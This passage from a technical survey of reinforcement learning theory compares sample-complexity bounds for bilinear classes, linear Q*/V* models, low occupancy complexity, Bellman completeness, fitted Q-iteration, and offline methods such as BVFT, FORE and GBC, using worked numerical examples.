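up to further logarithmic factors. The powers follow from the theorem. T is about dH, and ε_gen(m) is about H√(ln|F|/m). The bound H·√(dH)·H√(ln|F|/m) is at most ε when m is about dH⁵ ln|F|/ε². Multiplying by the HT ≈ dH² batches gives d²H⁷. On-policy estimation saves one factor of H, because the same episodes serve all steps.

For the V-type Bellman rank, the discrepancy can be as large as A times H + 1, and a separate corollary gives d²H⁷A ln|F|/ε². With rewards on the same scale, OLIVE's bound is d²H⁵A ln|F|/ε², which is smaller by a factor of H². One factor of H comes from BiLin-UCB collecting a batch for every step in each round, while OLIVE collects an elimination batch for only one step. The other comes from BiLin-UCB's constraint at each step, which must allow for the sampling errors of all T ≈ dH rounds, while OLIVE eliminates only about d times at each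 step. Although its bound is weaker here, the bilinear-class theorem also applies to linear mixture models, linear Bellman completeness, linear Q*/V* models and processes with low occupancy complexity.

### Replacing the dimension by information gain

The proof uses the dimension d only to bound the sum of ln(1 + u_t), so it also works in infinitely many dimensions if that sum stays small. For a set 𝒳 of vectors, the maximum information gain after n rounds is

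γₙ(λ; 𝒳) = maximum over x₁, …, xₙ in 𝒳 of ln det(I + (1/λ) · sum of xᵢxᵢᵀ).

This is the largest value that the sum in the elliptical potential lemma can take. With H steps, the total gain is the sum of the gains of the H sets of vectors Xₕ(f). Du and colleagues define the critical information gain as the smallest whole number k that is at least γₖ(λ; 𝒳). The average contribution per round over k rounds is then at most 1, as the proof requires. Theorem 5.2 is Theorem 5.1 with T equal to the critical information gain at λ = ε_gen(m)²/B_W², and its bound on the loss has the same form.

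The gain can be small when most directions matter little. Suppose that H = 1 and that the vectors have infinitely many entries, with entry j at most 2^{−j} in size. The determinant is at most the product of the diagonal entries, so

γₙ(λ) ≤ sum over j of ln(1 + n·4^{−j}/λ).

Entries with 4^{−j} far below λ/n add almost nothing to the information gain. With B_W = 1 and ε_gen = 0.01, λ is 0.0001 and the critical information gain is at most 59. The finite-dimensional formula gives 155 rounds for five dimensions and vectors of length at most 1.

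Bounding the lengths of the vectors does not by itself guarantee sample-efficient learning. Du and colleagues prove this with a two-action version of the tree of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, in which one leaf gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. Each state-action pair's feature vector is its own basis vector, so all features and parameters have length 1. Any algorithm still needs on the order of 2^H samples to come within 0.5 of the optimal value with probability 0.9. Every new path gives a new orthogonal direction, which adds ln(1 + 1/λ) to the information gain, so the gain grows in proportion to the number of rounds until the learner has tried most of the tree. In contextual bandits, the learner does not need a bound on the information gain.

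### What "reduction to supervised learning" means

Du and colleagues describe their theorem as a reduction to the generalisation error of a supervised learning problem. F affects the number of episodes only through ε_gen(m) and the dimension and lengths of the vectors. Any known uniform convergence bound for the discrepancies, including one for an infinite class or for neural networks, can therefore replace the ln|F| formula. If ε_gen(m) shrinks at least as fast as some fixed power of 1/m, the number of episodes is polynomial.

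But a small ε_gen(m) is not enough by itself. The linear functions in the lower bounds of Weisz and colleagues have a small ε_gen(m), but the bilinear structure fails there. That structure relates F to the decision process, and no supervised bound can establish it. Enlarging F to make it realizable may also increase the dimension d.

The supervised problem is also more demanding than usual. The learner needs uniform convergence under each of the TH distributions that its policies produce, and the error must be much smaller than the final loss, about 1,900 times smaller in the example.

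An ordinary supervised learning program cannot carry out BiLin-UCB's search, because it minimises a loss on a dataset, whereas BiLin-UCB has to find the hypothesis with the highest predicted value among those that satisfy H constraints. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the theorem bounds the number of episodes but not the amount of computation, and that a class large enough to be realizable may be too large to search.

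## What do linear Q*/V* and low occupancy complexity assume, and what do they give?

Du and colleagues introduced two learnable models along with the definition of bilinear classes. The linear Q*/V* model assumes that V* is linear as well as Q*, because a linear Q* alone does not make a problem learnable. Low occupancy complexity allows value functions of any form. Because an arbitrary class that contains Q* is not enough for learnability either, it assumes that the occupancy measures of the greedy policies lie in a low-dimensional space.

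### Linear Q*/V*

The learner knows two feature maps: φ(s, a) describes a state-action pair and ψ(s) describes a state. A process is a linear Q*/V* model if there are vectors w*ₕ and θ*ₕ, unknown to the learner, with

Q*ₕ(s, a) = ⟨w*ₕ, φ(s, a)⟩ and V*ₕ(s) = ⟨θ*ₕ, ψ(s)⟩

for every step, state and action. A hypothesis g is a list of weight pairs (wₕ, θₕ), one for each step, and d is the number of features in φ and ψ together. The rewards and transition probabilities do not have to be linear in anything.

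The discrepancy function is the Bellman error of g on one transition, with the next state's value computed from ψ:

ℓ(oₕ, g) = ⟨wₕ, φ(sₕ, aₕ)⟩ − rₕ − ⟨θₕ₊₁, ψ(sₕ₊₁)⟩.

The expected reward equals Q*ₕ(sₕ, aₕ) minus the expected value of V*ₕ₊₁(sₕ₊₁), and both of these are linear by assumption. Substituting them gives the average discrepancy on the path of π_f:

E_{π_f}[ ⟨wₕ − w*ₕ, φ(sₕ, aₕ)⟩ − ⟨θₕ₊₁ − θ*ₕ₊₁, ψ(sₕ₊₁)⟩ ].

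This is an inner product of the required form. Wₕ(g) stacks the weights wₕ and θₕ₊₁, and Xₕ(f) stacks the expected features of the state-action pair and the negated expected features of the next state. When g = f, the discrepancy is the Bellman error of f, so bilinear regret and data reuse both hold with equality.

If only Q* were linear, the learner would have to compute the next state's value as a maximum over actions, and the second term would become

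E_{π_f}[ maxₐ ⟨wₕ₊₁, φ(sₕ₊₁, a)⟩ − maxₐ ⟨w*ₕ₊₁, φ(sₕ₊₁, a)⟩ ].

The weights cannot be taken outside this expectation because the maximising action changes with the state and the weights. One can always factorise the term by listing the probability of every next state, but the dimension is then the number of states. Assuming that V* is linear removes the maximum, so the weights can be taken outside.

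Linear Q*/V* covers the case where the learner can sort states into G groups and states in the same group have the same Q* value for each action. Indicators for each pair of group and action make Q* linear, and indicators for each group make V* linear, so d = GA + G, where A is the number of actions. Suppose instead that the learner can sort state-action pairs into M groups with equal Q*. Q* is then linear in M indicators, but V* in a state is the largest value among the groups that its actions belong to, and the learner doesn't know which group is best. Indicators for every possible combination of groups would make V* linear, but with 20 groups and at least 20 actions there can be more than a million combinations. Du and colleagues note that this second model is outside their framework, although other methods can learn it.

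The bound for linear Q*/V* is of order

d³H⁶ ln(1/δ) / ε²

episodes, up to logarithmic factors. It does not depend on the number of states or actions. It is BiLin-UCB's bound for finite classes with on-policy estimation, except that d takes the place of ln|F|, because the uniform convergence error of a linear class is about H√(d/m).

The constants in the proof are enormous. For d = H = 5, ε = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and vectors of length at most 1, Du and colleagues' formulas for m and T multiply to about 5 × 10²⁴ episodes. In *A General Framework for Sample-Efficient Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) reduce the powers of d and H with an algorithm called OPERA, which also chooses hypotheses optimistically, but only from a small region around the one that best fits the data. With the total reward of an episode scaled to at most 1, as in their paper, Du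 and colleagues' bound is d³H⁴/ε² and OPERA's is d²H²/ε², which is smaller by a factor of 125 when d = H = 5.

### The requirement hidden in the hypothesis class

F does not contain every weight pair. Du and colleagues keep only those that satisfy

maxₐ ⟨wₕ, φ(s, a)⟩ = ⟨θₕ, ψ(s)⟩ in every state s.

The telescoping identity depends on this constraint because it cancels f's value for the next state at one step against f's greedy Q value at the following step. In the two-step example, suppose a hypothesis assigns 0.9 to going right from s₀, 0.9 to the value of y and 0.3 to the best action in y. Its greedy policy goes right and then left. On that path its Bellman error is 0.9 − 0 − 0.9 = 0 at step 1 and 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 at step 2, but it predicts a return of 0.9 and its policy earns 0.3. An optimistic learner would select this hypothesis in every round.

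The learner can apply the constraint without playing any episodes, but it must know the features of every state and action in advance, including states that no policy can reach. The features of an unreachable state can reveal the best action in a reachable one. Suppose that a reachable state s has two actions with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that ψ(s) = 1. The Q values are then w₁ and w₂, and the constraint is θ = max(w₁, w₂), which doesn't determine which action is better. Now add an unreachable state z, where both actions have features (1, 0) and ψ(z) = 1. The constraint in z is θ = w₁. Together the two constraints imply w₁ ≥ w₂, so the learner knows that the first action is optimal in s before playing any episodes.

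Weisz and colleagues doubt that designers can supply such features in practice. In robotics, for example, the reachable part of the state space often has a complicated shape. Features that make the optimal values linear over the whole space would have to encode that shape. They prefer to assume linearity only in the reachable states.

### TensorPlan and the lower bounds

A learner that sees a state's features only when it arrives there cannot filter F in advance. Weisz, Amortila and colleagues (2021) designed the algorithm TensorPlan for this case in *On Query-efficient Planning in MDPs under Linear Realizability*. It assumes that V* is linear but not that Q* is. In return, it needs a simulator that can restart from any state it has already encountered.

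TensorPlan keeps a set of candidate weight vectors θ and selects the one that predicts the highest value at the start. It then plays from the start, and in each state it uses the simulator to estimate, for every action,

Δₐ(θ) = expected reward + expected ⟨θ, ψ(next state)⟩ − ⟨θ, ψ(s)⟩.

If some action has Δₐ(θ) = 0, TensorPlan takes that action and continues. If none does, θ is not the value function of any deterministic policy, so TensorPlan discards θ and every other candidate that fails in the same state, then selects a new candidate. If a candidate passes in every state over enough runs, its predicted value is close to what its policy earns, by the same telescoping argument. Because TensorPlan chose the candidate optimistically, that policy is near-optimal.

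Some action has Δₐ(θ) = 0 exactly when the product of Δₐ(θ) over all actions is zero. Each factor is linear in the vector (1, θ), so the product is linear in the (d+1)^A products of A entries of that vector. Each failure adds an independent linear constraint in a space of that dimension, so without noise there can be at most (d+1)^A failures. With d = 10, this bound is 121 for two actions, 14,641 for four and 2.6 × 10¹⁰ for ten.

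With noise, the number of simulator queries TensorPlan makes is polynomial in (dH/ε)^A. The leading term grows like H^{4(A+1)}, so doubling the horizon multiplies it by 4,096 with two actions and by about a million with four. The same doubling multiplies the d³H⁶/ε² bound by 64. But TensorPlan has an advantage when V* is not linear, because it still competes with the best deterministic policy whose value function is linear.

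Weisz and colleagues' paper on few actions extends TensorPlan to problems where Q* and V* are both linear on the reachable states. The number of queries must still depend on the number of actions, because their hard process with a secret corner satisfies this assumption.

The process also shows why knowing all the features is not enough if linearity holds only in the reachable states. An episode effectively ends when the learner completes a guess close to the secret corner, so the states that would follow such a guess are unreachable. The set of reachable states therefore depends on the corner. If the learner knew this set, it could delete the other states, and BiLin-UCB's polynomial bound would apply.

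Splitting each choice into log₂ A binary choices would reduce A to 2, but the intermediate states would need their own features, and the lower bound implies that there is no general way to construct a small number of them.

The literature describes linear Q*/V* as learnable in some places and hard in others because the results make different assumptions about features and actions:

| Where Q* and V* are linear | When the learner sees the features | Number of actions | Cost |
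|---|---|---|---|
| all states | in advance | any | about d³H⁶/ε² episodes |
| reachable states | on arrival | fixed | polynomial in (dH/ε)^A simulator queries |
| reachable states | on arrival or in advance | at least about min(d^{1/4}, H^{1/2}) | 2^{Ω(min(d^{1/4}, H^{1/2}))} simulator queries |

Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that a sample-efficient algorithm needs either features known over the whole space or a small number of actions. These results concern the number of samples, not computation. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022) prove in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* that, unless NP = RP, no algorithm runs in polynomial time even with two actions.

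### Low occupancy complexity

Low occupancy complexity places no restriction on the shape of the value functions. A process and a class F have this property if F contains Q* and there are vectors βₕ(f) and φₕ(s, a) with d entries each such that, for every f in F,

dₕ^{π_f}(s, a) = ⟨βₕ(f), φₕ(s, a)⟩.

The learner does not need to know either vector. The derivation of W and X takes one line. The average Bellman error of g on the path of π_f is the sum, over all states and actions, of the occupancy times g's error there:

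Σ dₕ^{π_f}(s, a) · (gₕ − Tₕ gₕ₊₁)(s, a) = ⟨ βₕ(f), Σ φₕ(s, a) · (gₕ − Tₕ gₕ₊₁)(s, a) ⟩.

So Xₕ(f) = βₕ(f), and Wₕ(g) is the sum on the right, which is zero when g = Q*. Estimation is on-policy and uses the ordinary Bellman error as the discrepancy.

The number of episodes is of order d²H⁶ ln|F|/ε², up to logarithmic factors, as for any finite class with on-policy estimation. If the vectors have infinitely many dimensions, the critical information gain again replaces d. Chen and colleagues derive the same rate for OPERA under low occupancy complexity as under linear Q*/V*. That rate is d²H²/ε² on their reward scale, which corresponds to a class with ln|F| of about d.

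The derivation assumes nothing about the form of g, so F can be a class of neural networks. A network with a million 32-bit parameters has at most 2^{32,000,000} settings, so ln|F| is at most 2.2 × 10⁷. With d = 4, H = 10 and ε = 1, the bound is about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ episodes, ignoring constants and other logarithmic factors. The bound doesn't depend on the number of states, but it is far beyond any experiment.

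### A process that satisfies the condition

Suppose that at step 1 the learner goes left or right. Going left leads to room X with probability 0.8, and going right leads there with probability 0.3; otherwise the learner ends up in room Y. At step 2 it sees one of 1,000 pictures of the room, chosen uniformly at random, and takes one of two actions.

Step 2 has 2,000 possible states, but the two rooms act as hidden states, so the distributions over the pictures span only 2 dimensions, whatever functions F contains.

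This count covers only the distribution over states, while the definition above covers states and actions together, which makes it much stricter. If the greedy policies of F can choose an action separately for each picture, their state-action occupancies at step 2 span 2,002 dimensions, one for each picture and two for the rooms. If all of these policies take the same action for every picture of a room, the occupancies span only 4. The state-action condition therefore restricts F through its greedy policies, although Du and colleagues describe F as otherwise arbitrary. A flexible network whose policy reacts to individual pictures would violate the condition even in this simple process.

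Du and colleagues also mention a state-only version, in which dₕ^{π_f}(s) = ⟨βₕ(f), μₕ(s)⟩ and the learner takes a uniformly random action at the step under test. The state-action condition implies the state-only one with the same d, because summing over actions preserves linearity. Du and colleagues do not give a separate bound for the state-only version, but it implies a V-type Bellman rank of at most d, so their bound for that rank applies and gives d²H⁷A ln|F|/ε² episodes. In the picture process this bound applies with d = 2 for any F that contains Q*, but it includes the factor A.

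F must still be small enough to learn from data. If every picture had its own unrelated rewards, a class containing Q* would need thousands of free parameters, and ln|F| would grow accordingly.

### A process that violates it

Now consider a problem with ten steps and a choice of left or right at each. The state records all the earlier choices. The only reward comes at the last step, and it is 1 with probability equal to the fraction of the ten choices that went left.

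At step 10 there are 512 states and 1,024 state-action pairs, and a deterministic policy puts all its probability on one pair. If F has a greedy policy for each sequence of choices, the occupancies are 1,024 different unit vectors, so d = 1,024. Each extra step doubles d.

The same process is a linear Q*/V* model with only four features. The vector φ(s, a) contains the number of lefts so far, including a, and the constant 1, while ψ(s) contains the number of lefts before the current step and the constant 1. The best policy always goes left, so V*ₕ(s) = (lefts before step h + 11 − h)/10, which is linear in ψ(s). Q* is likewise linear in φ(s, a). Evidence from one path now applies to paths that share no state with it after the first step, because the same few weights determine the value of both.

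| | Linear Q*/V* | Low occupancy complexity |
|---|---|---|
| What has d dimensions | Q* and V* | occupancy measures of greedy policies |
| Features | known in every state | may be unknown |
| Hypotheses | weight pairs whose values match in every state | any form, but the greedy policies must satisfy the condition |
| Episodes, up to logarithms | d³H⁶/ε² | d²H⁶ ln\|F\|/ε² |
| d for the pictures, with unrelated rewards | thousands | 2 in the state-only version |
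| d for the ten-step tree | 4 | 1,024 |

### When the features have to be learned

Unlike BiLin-UCB, the algorithm FORCRL from *Reinforcement Learning in Low-Rank MDPs with Density Features* (2023) estimates the features that describe the occupancies, for processes with low-rank transitions. It starts from a set of candidate features that contains the true ones, fits distributions to a fixed dataset by maximum likelihood, and then uses regression to estimate the occupancy measure of any given policy.

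*Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics* (Amortila, Foster and colleagues, 2024) studies linear Q*/V* and low occupancy complexity when the learner sees only images. Each image comes from exactly one hidden state, but the learner has to find the right decoder in a class Φ of candidates. For linear Q*/V*, the number of episodes needed does not remain polynomial in ln|Φ| and the complexity of the problem with visible states. A learner may know the features of every hidden state, but without the decoder it cannot tell which features belong to the image it sees.

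For low occupancy complexity, the guarantee fails if only the optimal policies of the candidate models satisfy the condition. Du and colleagues' definition is close to this case, since it covers only the greedy policies of F. The guarantee still holds if the state-only condition holds for every policy on the hidden states, including random ones. Random policies matter in the picture process because a learner with the wrong decoder may well run a policy that goes left for 300 of a room's 1,000 pictures and right for the others. At the level of the room, this policy acts like one that goes left at random 30% of the time, and it need not be optimal for any candidate model.

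## What does Bellman completeness add, and when is it needed?

The linear Q*/V* model removes the maximum over next actions by assuming that V* is linear. Bellman completeness handles the same maximum by requiring that applying the Bellman operator to any function in F gives another function in F. Most theory about learning from a fixed dataset relies on Bellman completeness, which for linear functions also gives an online learner a better bound than BiLin-UCB's.

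### A condition that extra functions can break

The learner has a set of functions Fₕ for each step h and can combine functions from different steps freely. F is Bellman complete if, at every step h, applying the Bellman operator Tₕ to any function in Fₕ₊₁ gives a function in Fₕ. After step H the only function is zero. Completeness implies realizability, because T_H turns the zero function into Q*_H, which must then lie in F_H, and repeating the argument backwards shows that Q*ₕ lies in Fₕ at every earlier step.

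Realizability does not imply completeness. Chen and Jiang (2019) point out in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* that adding functions to a class never destroys realizability but can destroy completeness. In the two-step example, the class that contains only Q* is complete. If we add k, which agrees with Q* except that it assigns 0.9 to both actions in y, the class is still realizable but no longer complete. T₁ turns k's step-2 values into 0.6 for left and 0.9 for right at s₀, and no function in F₁ has these values. Adding the faulty function f, which has these values at s₀, makes the class complete again.

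Adding a feature to a linear class can also destroy completeness. In the ten-step process where the final reward depends on the fraction of left turns, let m be the number of lefts so far, including the current action. The class of linear functions wm + b is complete, since the best next action adds max(w, 0) to the value whatever m is, and the result is again linear in m. Suppose we add m² as a third feature. The class then contains m² − 5m at step 4, whose greedy value, as a function of the lefts after step 3, is 0, −4, −6 and −4 for m = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The only quadratic through the first three points equals −6 at m = 3, so the larger class is not complete, even though Q* is still linear in the features, with a weight of zero on m².

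Suppose states are divided into groups and F contains every function that gives the same values to all states in a group. Chen and Jiang prove that F is complete if and only if any two states in a group have the same expected reward for each action and the same probability of moving into each group. This condition, known as bisimulation, is stricter than equal Q* values. For example, suppose a group contains two states with Q* values of 0.5. One gives a reward of 0.5 immediately, while the other gives no reward but leads to a state that gives 0.5. Applied to the zero function, the Bellman operator gives 0.5 in the first state and 0 in the second, so the result does not belong to F.

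### The double-sampling problem

A learner would like to find the f with the smallest average squared Bellman error, but its data contain only one random next state for each transition. Write Y_f = rₕ + maxₐ′ fₕ₊₁(sₕ₊₁, a′) for the observed target. Its mean, given the state and action, is (Tₕ fₕ₊₁)(s, a). The squared temporal-difference error, (fₕ(s, a) − Y_f)², therefore has the expectation

(fₕ − Tₕ fₕ₊₁)(s, a)² + Var(Y_f, given s and a).

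The variance depends on f but does not measure its accuracy, so minimising the sum favours functions whose values vary little across next states.

Suppose an episode starts in state s, where both actions lead to u or v with equal probability and pay nothing. The second step ends the episode. The class contains Q* and a faulty function j:

| State | Action | Reward | Q* | j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
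| s | either | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| u | left | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| u | right | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| v | either | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

If the data come from random actions, the squared temporal-difference errors over the two steps average 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 for Q* and 0.09 + 0.0425 = 0.1325 for j. The learner therefore selects j however much data it has. The greedy policy for j goes right in u and earns 0.4 on average instead of 0.5. The squared Bellman errors, which exclude the variance, are 0 for Q* and 0.0425 for j.

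Drawing two independent next states from the same state and action would solve the problem, which is why it is called the double-sampling problem. The expected product of the two temporal-difference errors equals the squared Bellman error, because the independent noise averages out. Usually, only a learner with a simulator can draw the second sample.

### How regression removes the noise

Completeness allows the learner to estimate the variance and subtract it. Let Lₕ(g; f) be the average of (g(s, a) − Y_f)² over the data distribution μ, and let ‖·‖² denote the average square under μ. For every g,

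Lₕ(g; f) = ‖g − Tₕ fₕ₊₁‖² + E_μ[ Var(Y_f) ].

The variance term does not depend on g, because f alone determines the target. Subtracting the smallest loss that any g in Fₕ achieves on the same targets gives

Lₕ(fₕ; f) − min over g of Lₕ(g; f) = ‖fₕ − Tₕ fₕ₊₁‖² − min over g of ‖g − Tₕ fₕ₊₁‖².

If F is complete, some g equals Tₕ fₕ₊₁, so the last term is zero, leaving exactly the squared Bellman error. The class {Q*, j} is complete. At step 1, the subtraction removes 0.25 from the loss of Q* and 0.09 from the loss of j. The total losses become 0 for Q* and 0.0425 for j, so the learner chooses Q*.

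Without completeness, the subtraction can also remove real errors. In the incomplete class {Q*, k}, k's value for going right at s₀ is 0.6 too low given its own values at step 2. But the only function in F₁ has the same error, so the difference is zero and the test does not detect the error.

Chen and Jiang analyse an algorithm that chooses the f whose largest difference, over all g, is smallest. Each g comes from a separate helper class 𝒢, which must contain Tₕ fₕ₊₁ for every f in F. Suppose a learner chooses among models of the environment, F contains every model's optimal value function, and 𝒢 contains the result of applying every model's Bellman operator to every function in F. The logarithm of the size of 𝒢 is then at most twice the logarithm of the number of models. The conditions hold as long as one of the models is correct, so a model-based learner does not need a separate completeness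 assumption.

### Fitted Q-iteration

Fitted Q-iteration implements the same idea as a sequence of ordinary regressions on a fixed dataset of n transitions (s, a, r, s′), with each state-action pair drawn from μ.

1. Start with any function f₀ in F.
2. In round i, label each pair (s, a) with the target r + γ maxₐ′ fᵢ₋₁(s′, a′), where γ is the discount factor.
3. Let fᵢ be the function in F with the smallest average squared error on these targets, and go on to the next round.
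4. After the last round, return the greedy policy of the final function.

Chen and Jiang note that a deep Q-network (DQN), run on a fixed dataset with a slowly changing target, approximates this procedure. The guarantee holds even when the iteration oscillates instead of converging.

The data must also cover the state-action pairs that other policies would reach. The concentrability coefficient C is the smallest number such that dₕ^π(s, a) ≤ C·μ(s, a) for every policy, step, state and action. Suppose the data for the two-step example come from a policy that goes left nine times in ten and then acts at random. The pair "right in y" has probability 0.05 at step 2 of the data, while the greedy policy π_f always reaches it, so C = 20. The average squared error of f in the data is 0.05 × 0.8² = 0.032, and 20 times this is 0.64, the squared error on the path of π_f. If the policy that collected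 the data never went right, C would be infinite.

For a complete F, Chen and Jiang prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ and after enough rounds, the loss is at most

(2/(1 − γ)²) · √C · V_max · √(56 ln(|F|²/δ) / (3n)),

where V_max is the largest possible discounted return. The factors come from separate steps of the proof:

| Factor | Source |
|---|---|
| V_max·√(56 ln(\|F\|²/δ)/(3n)) | root mean squared error of one regression, under μ |
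| √C | change from μ to the states that other policies reach |
| 1/(1 − γ) | build-up of regression errors over the rounds |
| 1/(1 − γ) | losses of the greedy policy at every later step |
| 2 | errors in the value of the best action and in the value of the chosen one |

The learner needs on the order of C ln(|F|/δ)/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴) transitions to bring the loss below ε·V_max. With C = 10, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a million hypotheses, the bound, including its constants, gives about 2.3 × 10¹⁰ transitions.

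Completeness also improves the rate in n. The regression compares each g with the true target function Tf, and the variance of the difference between their losses is at most 4V_max²‖g − Tf‖². This variance shrinks as g approaches Tf, so the mean squared error falls like 1/n instead of 1/√n. Earlier analyses by Munos and Szepesvári (2008) and others, which covered infinite classes, gave a loss bound that fell like n^{−1/4}, which would correspond to 1/ε⁴ transitions.

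With a finite horizon, the learner fits one function per step, from step H back to step 1. It fits each fₕ by regression onto Tₕ fₕ₊₁, so every Bellman error is small under the data. The two-term bound on the loss then grows like H√C, rather than H²√C as in the discounted version.

### When can a dataset have good coverage?

Whether C can be small depends on the process as well as the data. The tree of Krishnamurthy and colleagues has two actions and 80 steps. Any data distribution gives some leaf a probability of at most 2⁻⁸⁰, but one policy reaches that leaf every time, so C is at least 10²⁴. Chen and Jiang use this tree to show that no algorithm learns from a polynomial number of samples, even with a realizable F, a complete helper class and the freedom to choose the data distribution.

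Coverage is much easier in processes with few hidden states. If each observation comes from one of Z hidden states, Chen and Jiang show that some distribution has C ≤ ZA, however many observations there are. Every policy produces a mixture of the same Z distributions over observations. Take at most Z of these mixtures whose weight vectors span the largest volume. Any other mixture is a combination of them with coefficients between −1 and 1, since swapping in a mixture with a coefficient outside that range would increase the volume. Its probability of any observation is therefore at most Z times their average. Taking random actions multiplies the bound by A. For a grid with 100 cells and four actions, C is at most 400 even if the learner sees only images, provided the data have already been collected from the right mixture.

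### Can an offline learner do without completeness?

Chen and Jiang conjectured that realizability and a small C are not enough, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) proved it. Its hard problems have two actions, C ≤ 16, and a class F of only two functions that contains the value function of every policy, not just Q*. Any algorithm still needs on the order of S^{1/3} samples, where S is the number of states, so 10³⁰ states require about 10¹⁰ samples. The result holds with a constant gap between the best and second-best action, and a three-step version exists.

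The difficulty comes from what Foster and colleagues call over-coverage. The dataset includes states that no policy can reach, and these create misleading correlations that leave the learner uncertain about the dynamics. An online learner would never reach these states. It could run the greedy policies of both functions and keep the better one.

Restricting the data to states that some policy reaches does not remove the problem. For data from a mixture of policies, Foster and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed is at least of order min(S^{1/3}/(log S)², 2^{C/32}, 2^{1/(1−γ)}). Here the data come from an exploratory policy at some steps, but many of the states it visits are unreachable at other steps. Realizability and concentrability alone therefore cannot give a polynomial guarantee, although completeness is only one of the assumptions that could make one possible.

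*Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (Xie and Jiang, 2020) strengthens the coverage assumption instead. Its algorithm, BVFT (Batch Value-Function Tournament), compares hypotheses in pairs. For functions f and f′, it rounds the values of both to a grid and groups state-action pairs that share the same rounded f value and the same rounded f′ value. It then regresses f's Bellman targets onto functions that are constant on each group, and measures how far the result is from f. BVFT chooses the f whose largest distance over all f′ is smallest.

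Regression onto groups only takes averages, so it never amplifies the largest error, and if the grouping can represent Q*, then Q* is the only function that the regression leaves unchanged. The grouping can represent Q*, up to rounding, whenever Q* is one of the two functions being compared. Q* therefore passes every comparison, and any other f fails when it is compared with Q*. The argument doesn't depend on the results of comparisons between two wrong functions.

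BVFT needs on the order of C² ln(|F|/δ)/(ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸) transitions. This is C/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴) times the bound for fitted Q-iteration, a factor that reflects the number of groups and equals 10⁷ in the example with C = 10. The coefficient C is also larger than before, because Xie and Jiang require that every action have probability at least 1/C_A in every state of the data, and that P(s′ | s, a) ≤ C_S·μ(s′) for every transition, with C = C_A·C_S. The second condition also restricts transitions out of unreachable states, which the concentrability coefficient ignores.

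The tournament also has to compare every pair in F, which is infeasible for a class of exponential size but practical for choosing among a few trained networks. *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a running time of order m²n for m candidates and n data points. Ten candidates and a million transitions take about 10⁸ operations, while a million candidates with the same data would take about 10¹⁸.

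Another way to avoid assuming completeness is to estimate how often a policy visits each state instead of how valuable each state is. Van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, estimate the ratio ω(s, a) between the policy's occupancy and the data distribution. The policy's value is then the average of ω times the reward over the data. In the two-step example with C = 20, the greedy policy of f has a ratio of 1/0.05 = 20 for going right in y, and its true value is 0.05 × 20 × 0.1 = 0.1.

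The algorithm, FORE, starts from a guess for the ratio, moves the weighted data one transition forward under the policy, mixes in the starting distribution, and fits a new ratio to the result. It measures the error of each fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how much two distributions differ. Moving two distributions through the same transitions cannot increase this divergence, and discounting multiplies it by γ. Projecting onto the class in the same divergence preserves this contraction, so the class only has to contain the true ratio. In value regression, by contrast, the Bellman operator for a fixed policy is stable when errors are averaged over the states the policy visits, but the regression averages them over the data.

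FORE does not contradict the lower bound of Foster and colleagues. That bound extends to evaluating a given policy, but it assumes realizable values, not realizable ratios. However, FORE only evaluates a given policy. Finding the best of a million policies would require a class that contains the ratio for each one.

Morimura (2026), in *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation*, supplements a large offline dataset with a small sample from the policy under evaluation. The method, GBC, uses the small sample to model the errors in an existing value estimate. It then groups states with similar predicted errors and corrects each group with averages from the offline dataset. If the error model learns from complete returns, GBC's error bound does not require Bellman completeness. If it learns from one-step targets, as in Morimura's experiments, the bound includes a term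 for how far functions of the predicted error are from being closed under the policy's transitions. This term does not vanish as the error model becomes more accurate. With γ = 0.9, its coefficient is 90, before a further factor for coverage. GBC nevertheless improved the original estimates in all the environments Morimura tested, which included a customer-management simulator and three continuous-control tasks.

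| Method | What the class must represent | What the data must cover | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-iteration | the Bellman update of every member | the states and actions of all policies | near-optimal policy |
| Chen and Jiang's method with models | the true model | the states and actions of all policies | near-optimal policy |
| BVFT | Q* | the outcome of every possible transition | near-optimal policy |
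| FORE | the occupancy ratio of one policy | the states and actions of that policy | value of that policy |
| GBC | the errors of an existing estimate | the states and actions of one policy, plus a sample from it | corrected values for that policy |

### Linear completeness online

An online learner does not need completeness to avoid double sampling. OLIVE and BiLin-UCB average the signed Bellman error over the states that one policy reaches, so the noise cancels before squaring. Low rank ensures that a few such averages are enough. Learning does not require completeness in models with low occupancy complexity or in linear mixture models, for example. For linear functions, though, the low rank follows from completeness.

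In the bilinear form that Du and colleagues give for this case, Xₕ(f) is the expected feature vector on the path of π_f, and Wₕ(g) contains the weights of g's Bellman residual, which are zero for Q*. In the ten-step process, with functions wₕm + bₕ, the residual weights before the last step are

( wₕ − wₕ₊₁, bₕ − bₕ₊₁ − max(wₕ₊₁, 0) ).

The maximum makes W non-linear in the weights, which the definition allows. Xₕ(f) consists of the expected number of lefts and the constant 1, so two policies with different expected numbers of lefts at step h are enough to determine every hypothesis's average error at that step.

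The calculation for linear Q*/V* also applies here and gives BiLin-UCB a bound of about d³H⁶/ε² episodes. But BiLin-UCB does not use the fact that regression can estimate the Bellman update when the class is complete.

### ELEANOR

The algorithm ELEANOR, from *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues, 2020), does use it. In each episode, ELEANOR chooses weights θ̄₁, …, θ̄_H jointly to maximise the predicted value at the start, subject to two constraints at every step h.

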